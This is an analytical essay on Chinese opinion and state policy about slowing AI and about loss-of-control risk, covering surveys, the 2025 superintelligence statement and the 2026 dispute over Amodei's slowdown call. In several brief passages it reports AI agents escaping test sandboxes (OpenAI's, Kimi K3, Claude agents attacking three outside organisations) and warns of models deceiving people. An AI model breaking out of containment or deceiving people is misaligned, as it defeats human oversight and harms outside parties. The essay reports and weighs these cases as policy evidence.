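Within a week of the letter, Zeng and three colleagues had collected 566 anonymous answers to an online questionnaire. They published the results in *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) through two research centres, the Center for Long-term AI (CLAI) and a centre for AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAIEG). On 18–20 April 2024, another group surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University for *Survey* (2024) in China Brief, a publication of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute.

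| Survey | Question, shortened | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| CLAI and CAIEG, 2023 | Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months? | 27.39% yes; 5.65% pause all large models instead; 30.57% no; 29.51% a pause wouldn't work |
| CLAI and CAIEG, 2023 | Make an ethics, safety and governance framework mandatory for every large model used in social services? | 90.81% yes |
| China Brief, 2024 | Pause development of large-scale AI systems worldwide for at least six months? | 35.16% yes; 43.29% no; 21% neutral or uncertain |
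| China Brief, 2024 | Should the Chinese government regulate AI? | 85.3% yes; 6.03% no |

Chinese people probably want AI governed but not paused, as Zeng's survey suggests. However, the survey's wording produces much of the roughly three-to-one gap it found.

A pause would require somebody to stop work on a known kind of system for a known time. The framework question didn't specify the framework's contents, so each respondent could imagine one they liked, and few people will vote against ethics and safety in the abstract. The framework would also cover models "used in social services", which would leave a company free to train anything it wanted. Respondents didn't have to choose between the two, and 82.66% of those who opposed the pause supported the framework.

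The available answers also affect the results. Almost 30% of respondents to Zeng's survey said a pause wouldn't be effective, which doesn't show whether they would want an effective one. Not counting them, supporters of some kind of pause slightly outnumber opponents, by 33.04% to 30.57%. The students weren't offered that answer. If a little under half of the people who chose it in Zeng's survey had answered "no" instead, his survey would have shown about the same opposition as the students' survey.

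For a similar reason, 5.65% is a poor estimate of support for the broader pause. It counts only people who preferred that answer to the narrower one. When the students were asked only about a broad pause, 35% agreed. It helped that the question specified "worldwide", so they didn't have to imagine China stopping alone.

About 46% of people who worked on large models opposed the pause, the highest share of any group, yet 81% of them wanted the mandatory framework. Some opponents thought the benefits of AI outweighed the harm, while others thought the models were overrated and nothing to fear. One called the appeal "just a show". Supporters worried about opaque models, misuse, unemployment and human extinction.

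Four fifths of the students expected AI to do more good than harm, and only 17% worried that it could threaten the human race. American polls from 2023 found 51% to 61% in favour of a pause, but the pollsters asked while the letter was in the news. Neither Chinese sample represents the country. The students also gave their WeChat accounts to be paid, which may have made them less willing to disagree with official policy on regulation. They could probably answer more freely about a pause, since the state had no well-known position on the letter.

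### A ban on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a much shorter appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable. The statement sets no time limit and doesn't mention GPT-4 or any other existing model. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), distinguishes the ban from slowing AI down and recommends controllable tools for health, energy and education. Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said the proposal was not even a moratorium "in the usual sense".

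Two prominent Chinese scientists signed, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. Zhang Peng of Zhipu, who had signed the Beijing red lines, probably signed too, since the Future of Life Institute lists a "Peng Zhang" among the AI company executives without naming his company. There were about 65,000 signatures in the first weeks, and nobody seems to have counted the Chinese names among the rest.

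The reports don't quote any of the three on why they signed, but Yao had warned in June of that year that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. That October, Zeng Yi argued more generally that nobody had solid scientific evidence that superintelligence could be made safe, or a practical method for making it safe.

If the executive is Zhang Peng, his signature is the most interesting of the three because, according to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". He could support the ban and still pursue such a model if he expects self-improvement to level off near human ability, but if it doesn't, he will have helped build the kind of AI he asked governments to ban.

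### September 2026

The argument became much more heated when American AI companies themselves began to ask for a slowdown. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly". The same day, the American news site Axios reported warnings from three Anthropic researchers that AI out of human control could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig's translation in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026) shows that the Global Times, a nationalist Party tabloid, relayed those warnings quite neutrally.

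On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that leading laboratories must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him within a day. But Amodei also wanted the US government to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

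The Chinese replies came over the next two days. On Sunday, a Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to hold back China's AI and exclude China from global governance. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* quotes the editorial's argument that leaving China out would increase the "risks of loss of control". The editorial writers therefore accepted that control could be lost and blamed the Americans for making that more likely.

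Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay in state media the same day. He listed six main risks from AI, including one to the country's political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). Mint reports that Chen also called AI the "core engine" of a new technological revolution and the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. He named Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model as possible dangers to China's critical infrastructure. Most of the threats he described involved foreign adversaries, and he proposed stronger security as the remedy.

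On Monday 14 September China Daily, the state's main English-language newspaper, called the three executives' appeal a "coordinated play" to blunt China's progress, win friendly policies at home and keep investors excited. It compared the proposed coordination to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The editorial ended more mildly, with an appeal for the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

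On that Monday, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance. He asked all sides to promote open and inclusive development. The same day, the standards committee TC260 issued the third version of its safety framework, which includes a warning about self-improving AI. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* notes that Amodei had cited the same danger as a reason for caution.

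In the Global Times on 16 September, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought that Americans who wanted to slow down and Americans who refused to were both trying to contain China. That argument leads to the same conclusion whatever the Americans do, so it isn't much use for judging what they have done. Two days later, the newspaper's *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) made a better point, that the companies asking for restraint were still buying computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares.

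President Trump had called the concerns about AI a "hoax". He and Xi met in Washington on 24 September and agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Lee (2026) points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither side agreed to slow anything down.

### What the scientists said

The experts the Global Times cited that week were mostly technology analysts. Yao, Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin, who had all signed calls for restraint, don't appear in the main reports of the dispute. Their silence is hard to interpret, because once the foreign ministry had called the idea fearmongering, supporting it would have meant contradicting the government during a quarrel with the United States.

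The people who did speak were calmer than the editorials. Engineers at Chinese laboratories told reporters that the danger seemed distant because their labs were behind. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ on "how risks are framed and prioritised".

Gao Wen, a senior scientist, gave a clearer answer at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. "Development is paramount," he said, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). He opposed restrictions that hold AI back "because of one concern or another" and wanted rules to make systems trustworthy. His 2021 paper called catastrophe the default result of an intelligence explosion, but it asked for countermeasures rather than a pause, so he hasn't necessarily changed his mind. His remark shows that a Chinese scientist's warning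 about AI doesn't reliably indicate whether he wants it slowed.

Chinese readers can also consider an American safety argument on its merits. After Amodei published a long essay on AI risk in January 2026, an influential technology account on WeChat summarised it faithfully and with some admiration, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026).

### Would a slowdown freeze the American lead?

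The Chinese critics' best evidence comes from Amodei's essay. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, and should therefore keep their lead "as large as possible".

If American companies are eight months ahead and they alone stop for six months, their lead shrinks to two months, which helps China. If Chinese companies stop too, the lead stays at eight. Amodei's plan adds chip controls, which would slow Chinese companies whether they agreed or not, so American companies could slow down and still stay ahead. China Daily's complaint is a fair description of that part of the plan. It doesn't show that the danger is invented, because someone who wants to win can also be right about a risk.

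Amodei answers that no slowdown is possible without a lead, because a rival that didn't slow would pull ahead. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the British research group GovAI, asked people in Washington how big a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent excuse for not slowing down.

A commentary from Fudan University describes a pause that would be harder to call a trick. Leading laboratories in several countries would stop together, on the same conditions, and only if each could verify that the others had stopped. Chinese companies would remain in second place during the pause, but they wouldn't be the only ones restrained. The difficulty is verification, which is still at an early stage.

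### Time, and who needs it

The argument for slowing AI development is that safety research takes time, and a race leaves too little of it. The fifth Asilomar principle was based on the same concern, that developers would cut corners. Chinese scientists have provided some of the best support for this argument. If Zeng is right that people may need decades to give a superintelligence a reason to protect them, it is reckless for developers to race on a timescale of months.

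That estimate also weakens the case for a short pause, because six months is very little out of several decades. Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law suggests another argument against pausing, which is that safety can advance alongside capability. But the law doesn't cover cases where safety has fallen behind and can't catch up without a delay.

Many Chinese companies see being behind as reason enough not to slow down. Chan asks why they would agree to a slowdown if they don't think a crisis is imminent. In 2023 Zhou Hongyi spoke of a two-year gap, but by 2026 engineers were talking about a gap of months.

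Being behind also protects a country only from its own models, not from foreign ones. OpenAI's escaped agent got into another company's systems, and a similar agent could get into systems outside the United States. A trailing country therefore has good reason to want the leader to slow down, and Chen's essay treated American models as a threat to Chinese infrastructure. Beijing could have welcomed American restraint while rejecting the chip controls. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China offers the explanation, in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, that China takes the risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

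Americans often draw a stronger conclusion. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) sets out the argument in steps: America must slow down, it can't unless China does, China won't, and so America can't. The weak step is the claim that China won't. In September China rejected a plan by private companies that came with tighter chip controls, while Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". No American government has offered China a slowdown that would bind both countries equally, so nobody knows how China would respond to one.

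## Has the scientists' concern reached China's leaders, and is it sincere?

The scientists' language has certainly reached China's leaders. In July 2026 Xi Jinping publicly asked for measures against "loss of control" of AI, and that November a Party journal warned that AI might threaten human survival. It is less clear whether the leaders mean the same thing by this language as Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi do. So far the state has pushed much harder to regulate what chatbots tell people than to keep AI under human control.

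### From an ambassador to Xi

On 18 July 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", as MIRI quotes him. Zeng warned the same meeting about extinction. Ambassadors normally read out a text that their ministry has approved, so Zhang's remarks were probably prepared before Zeng spoke and were not a response to him.

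That October Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative, which the foreign ministry published. This carried more weight than a speech in New York, because ministries have to show that they are carrying out a leader's initiative, as the standards committee TC260 did with its first safety framework. The initiative supports using technology to prevent AI risks and holding talks at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. Yao and Xue Lan co-wrote a warning about extinction the same month, but the timing is not evidence that either contributed to the initiative.

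Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that if "reckless competition among countries" continued, the world would see a "gray rhino", meaning a large and obvious danger that people ignore. A vice premier speaks for the government, but Ding's audience was foreign politicians and business people. Since he blamed competition between countries, he may have been thinking of American chip controls as much as of AI escaping human control. We can only guess whether any scientist influenced him.

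In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a global AI framework "as soon as possible" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and China proposed a new international organisation for AI. The conference also released an action plan, whose opening lines call AI an "international public good" (Xinhua, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The foreign ministry put the plan on its website, so it is official policy, but it isn't binding. Scientists worried about loss of control held their own session at the conference through the safety association CnAISDA. They may have influenced the plan, but their presence doesn't show that they did.

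Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, went further at the next year's conference. He asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control", and near the end he called for measures "to forestall loss of control". Xi had asked for control before, but Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was his first known mention of loss of control for AI in particular, after he raised it for future technologies in general at a Politburo study session in January. In the conference speech, Xi also described AI as a "fine steed" that should gallop with "both speed and stability", whereas the ambassador had called it a wild horse.

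Nothing in Chinese politics outranks a speech by Xi, and the case that scientists have influenced China's leaders is also strongest for his speeches. Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning, who have both warned about losing control of AI, have each briefed the Politburo on the technology. But outsiders see only summaries of such sessions and can't tell whether either man raised the danger.

The most alarming statement appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. The essay, signed "Qing Yuan" (probably a pen name), warns that frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints. It adds that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs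 adds that some may read it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. That reading is reasonable, since no leader signed the essay. But the journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later in a shorter article, so the editors evidently didn't consider it a mistake.

Qing Yuan does not name any scientists. Gao's group wrote about an intelligence explosion in 2021, but the remark about models breaking away is closer to the examples in TC260's September framework, many of which came from Western tests and accidents. American experiments may therefore have alarmed the author as much as any Chinese scientist did.

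The warning about survival also takes up just one sentence of a long essay. Qing Yuan gives far more space to export controls, the rich countries' share of AI and the role of the United Nations. He or she wants to keep AI under human control, but suggests that countries begin with less sensitive subjects such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief. These projects are sensible, but they would do little to reduce the danger from an AI with its own goals.

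### Have the scientists convinced them?

Some Western observers think Chinese officials increasingly share the scientists' fears. Sheehan has argued that official uses of *anquan* (safety or security) have started to include existential risk, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us", according to China Media Project. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the national emergency plan, which lists AI incidents alongside earthquakes, as a sign that officials think AI could soon cause mass casualties. The list is weak evidence for that, because a government can monitor a risk without expecting it soon, and an AI *anquan* incident could be a data leak.

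The *Qiushi* essay is better evidence, mainly because the journal explains the Party's thinking to its own officials, while Davos and the Security Council are good places to impress foreigners. But foreign analysts also read *Qiushi*, and this issue appeared three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen.

Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, came back from the 2026 Shanghai conference fairly convinced. In the report by Graylin and colleagues, he calls Xi's reference to safety "groundbreaking" and repeats a leading safety researcher's joke that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". He thinks the Chinese debate is starting to move beyond public safety and social stability.

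Arcesati is more careful and doesn't find it clear that the leaders worry about alignment. The best hint she finds that they might is Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks, since an inherent risk could be a flaw in the model itself. But an essay in the Party's theory journal the day before his speech seemed to use "human control" more broadly, to include people keeping their own judgement and power in an age of AI, which someone could want without having thought about superintelligence.

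### What does Beijing gain by talking about it?

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group connects the new language to China's market position. While Chinese models lagged, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Now that the models are close to the frontier, she writes in the same DigiChina collection, China's leaders must show that they share other countries' concerns if they want to lead and to win customers abroad. She leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic". Her account explains the timing fairly well, but a sincere change of mind would too, because people tend to take a danger more seriously once they are close to creating it.

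The new World AI Cooperation Organization fits her account. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, founded it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi spoke. No major Western democracy joined. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China sees the organisation as an attempt to compete with the United States over AI governance and to get poorer countries to use Chinese technology. Alvin Graylin, who also attended the conference, agrees about the intention but notes that the programme closely matches what the United Nations wants to do for the same countries.

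Safety is also a useful argument against American chip controls. Right after demanding human control, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which is the usual Chinese complaint about American export rules. Several people at Chinese laboratories told Graylin that if Washington really cared about safety, it would allow them more computing power, because laboratories that are short of it cut corners. They have a point, since testing does use a lot of chips, but a laboratory that got more chips could just as easily use them to train a bigger model.

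### Whose safety?

Another explanation is that China's leaders mostly use "safety" to mean the Party's own safety. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, presents China's AI race as inseparable from the need to preserve Party control. The best evidence for this, from Alex Colville of China Media Project, is the content standard that chatbots must pass. One of the main bodies behind the standard helped write sample test questions that can treat advocating human rights as a threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity".

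China Media Project then asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and said the government works hard for all ethnic groups. Alibaba's model recommended a few, along with some government-sponsored ones. The refusals were the safe answers under the sample questions' definition. Zhipu also regularly sends people to international AI safety meetings, and its executives have signed statements on red lines.

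In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six AI risks and put political security first, according to a summary in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. He feared that enemies would use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours. The list continued with cyberattacks, leaked secrets, American dominance of the technology, disruption of social governance and changes in warfare. It didn't include loss of control, and Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that Chen didn't mention human extinction.

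But Chen's ministry exists to catch spies and subversives, so his order of priorities isn't surprising. Twelve days earlier Wang Lihong, an official of the internet regulator, which censors chatbots, had given a different list of five risks. The second was that leaps in models' abilities were overturning the old approach to safety and that "extreme loss-of-control risks" were appearing, according to TMTPost's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). The fifth was "technological hegemony", by which she presumably meant the United States. Wang named the scientists' fear and Chen didn't, so neither official's list can be taken as the view of China's leaders as a whole.

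### What the state has done

The leaders' conduct is better evidence of their sincerity than lists are. If they are afraid of losing control of AI, they should be willing to make sacrifices for safety that a government seeking only influence or censorship would not.

| Conduct | If they fear losing control of AI | If they want influence abroad | If they fear for the Party's rule | China's record to late 2026 |
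|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money for safety research | Large budgets for testing and alignment | Enough for conferences and a few visible institutes | Money for filtering and monitoring | State institutions do much of the research; total spending unknown |
| Binding duties on developers | Compulsory tests for dangerous abilities | Voluntary frameworks with English versions | Compulsory tests of political content | Compulsory content tests; frontier risks mostly in voluntary guidance |
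| Delaying a release | Holding back models that fail danger tests | Few delays, since they help competitors | Holding back chatbots that give the wrong political answers | Chatbots waited for rules in 2023; no known delay over loss of control |
| Foreign testers | Early access, because they may find faults | Access when it improves China's standing | No access to sensitive systems | Anyone can test open models; no known early access |

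The weakness of China's binding AI requirements is the strongest evidence against the idea that fear of runaway AI drives its policy. Leaders with that fear would presumably want someone to have the power to examine the most capable models before release. Triolo thinks Shanghai AI Laboratory may be the country's most capable tester, but he finds little public evidence that it can legally demand a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its results affect a regulator's approval. Lu also describes the requirements on foundation models as modest. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, cites a report that says existing rules are enforced through "selective and uneven" campaigns that follow the wishes of the state or Party.

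It is still early to judge Xi's speech, however. Schaefer expects it to lead to more testing of models' abilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. Officials are already drafting a compulsory standard on AI agents. If it includes tests for deception or escape, the leaders' concern will look much more likely to be sincere than it does now.

We can learn little from spending on AI safety so far, because no total has been published. The state pays for universities and laboratories that study frontier safety, and their output has grown quickly. But Shanghai AI Laboratory also builds models, so even with a complete budget, it would be unclear how much of the spending on chips and salaries to count as safety.

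A test of the third row may be coming. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that officials were considering tighter export controls on advanced models, after meetings with companies about restricting access from abroad. Laboratory leaders told Graylin they had felt no pressure to close their models. Arcesati can't tell whether officials are worried about the models' danger or about leaking know-how. It would help to see who loses access, because a model too dangerous for foreign users would also be too dangerous for Chinese users. A restriction that applied only abroad would therefore probably have little to do with loss of control.

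China looks open to foreign testers, largely because its companies choose to publish the weights of so many models. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around one of the British AI Security Institute's sandboxes, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. But published weights give testers access only from the day of release, which is too late to stop a dangerous model.

Censorship best explains the binding rules, and the search for influence explains much of the diplomacy, but neither rules out real fear of AI. A Party that won't share power has good reason to worry about a machine it can't switch off, and a government can believe in a danger while also using it to criticise Washington. Some of the same companies and scientists also work on both content control and AI safety. Colville found that ten of the 17 companies that made safety promises in December 2024 contributed to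 the content standard. So did two scientists who have written about international AI safety with Sheehan and Scott Singer.

### The same test for the West

American companies do better than Chinese ones on some of these measures. Several have let the British institute test models before release, and Anthropic released a safeguarded counterpart of its Mythos model. Anthropic also disclosed in July 2026 that its Claude agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked three outside organisations, according to Finkel's *Can Trump and Xi cooperate to guide humanity through the AI revolution*. That was a damaging admission, but five months earlier the company had dropped its promise to pause development.

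The US federal government does worse than the companies. California has binding rules for frontier developers, but Trump has said that the country doesn't need guardrails, only a "strong and smart (high IQ!) president". If people judged American sincerity by the president's conduct, as they often judge China's by the Party's, they would think the scientists in Berkeley were there only for show.

Western motives are mixed too. Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* reports that Dario Amodei wants to slow AI development but also to widen the American lead over China. Many Chinese engineers have concluded that he wants the slowdown because it would widen that lead. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI to everyone, and compared permanent control by Anthropic to Hitler getting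 the atomic bomb first. The comparison is grotesque, but ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* found that the online response was overwhelmingly supportive. The article expresses concern that the Chinese people with the closest contact with American AI researchers are starting to see them only as hostile to China.

Liu also said he keeps building AI that he expects to end his own career because other companies' models would end it even if he stopped. People at American laboratories make much the same argument about China.

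### Is a reckless China a good reason not to regulate?

Opponents of AI rules in the West often cite China as a reason not to adopt them. Finkel reports that Trump called the demand for a slowdown a plot that would benefit China. This argument is strongest if China is reckless, or at least certain to keep developing AI whatever anyone else does.

Kristy Loke, a researcher who contributed to the Asia Society's collection from Shanghai, rejects that picture. She argues that Beijing has regulated AI since 2023 and that Chinese companies have kept up regardless. She is right that China regulates AI, though most of the rules it enforces concern content. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the Cambridge workshops with Zeng, criticised the story of a race in a 2025 paper called *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He found little evidence that China was racing for superintelligence as Americans described, and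 feared that people who acted on the story would start such a race. His evidence has since weakened, because Zhipu now openly plans to build self-improving AI, but his fear of a self-fulfilling story has held up rather well.

MIRI's three-page memo of July 2026, *Promising Signals*, makes the hopeful case by selecting favourable evidence. As the title indicates, every item is a warning about AI or an offer to cooperate. The memo quotes Xi as far as "always under human control" and stops just before his complaint about overstretched national security. It traces China's willingness to cooperate back to the 2017 State Council plan without mentioning that the plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation. It also doesn't mention that China's compulsory safety tests put politics first.

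Sceptics reply that declarations are easy to make. In September 2026, for example, after Trump renamed AI "super intelligence", the foreign ministry said China "respects" the new wording (The Straits Times, *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*). *My assessment of the Chinese AI safety community*, a post on LessWrong, argues more harshly that Chinese scientists have learned which phrases please Western colleagues, and that "China wants to win". This is a fair warning about statements in English, but it is less convincing about an essay written for Party officials, or about scientists who raised the danger when nobody in power had asked them to. Wanting to win is also compatible with caring about safety.

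Even if Xi's words commit him to little, they can help people who want rules. Chinese scholars have had the most success when they asked for something the leadership already favoured, and anyone in Beijing who wants compulsory tests for dangerous AI abilities can now quote him.

China's sincerity also matters less to most regulation than the argument assumes. It is relevant to a law that would slow American companies down, but much less so to one that makes them report accidents or let outsiders check their tests, since neither requirement would give China much of an advantage.

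Some forms of cooperation don't require sincerity. At one session in Shanghai, Graylin heard speakers propose the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 as a model. The United States and the Soviet Union made it to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies, although they expected to remain adversaries. For AI, the United States and China would agree on what counts as an incident, how to report it and how serious it must be before one side calls the other. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that he and Xi would have "joint guardrails", though China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. The Chinese experts and executives Graylin met were willing to cooperate, but they doubted that the United States would keep its word.
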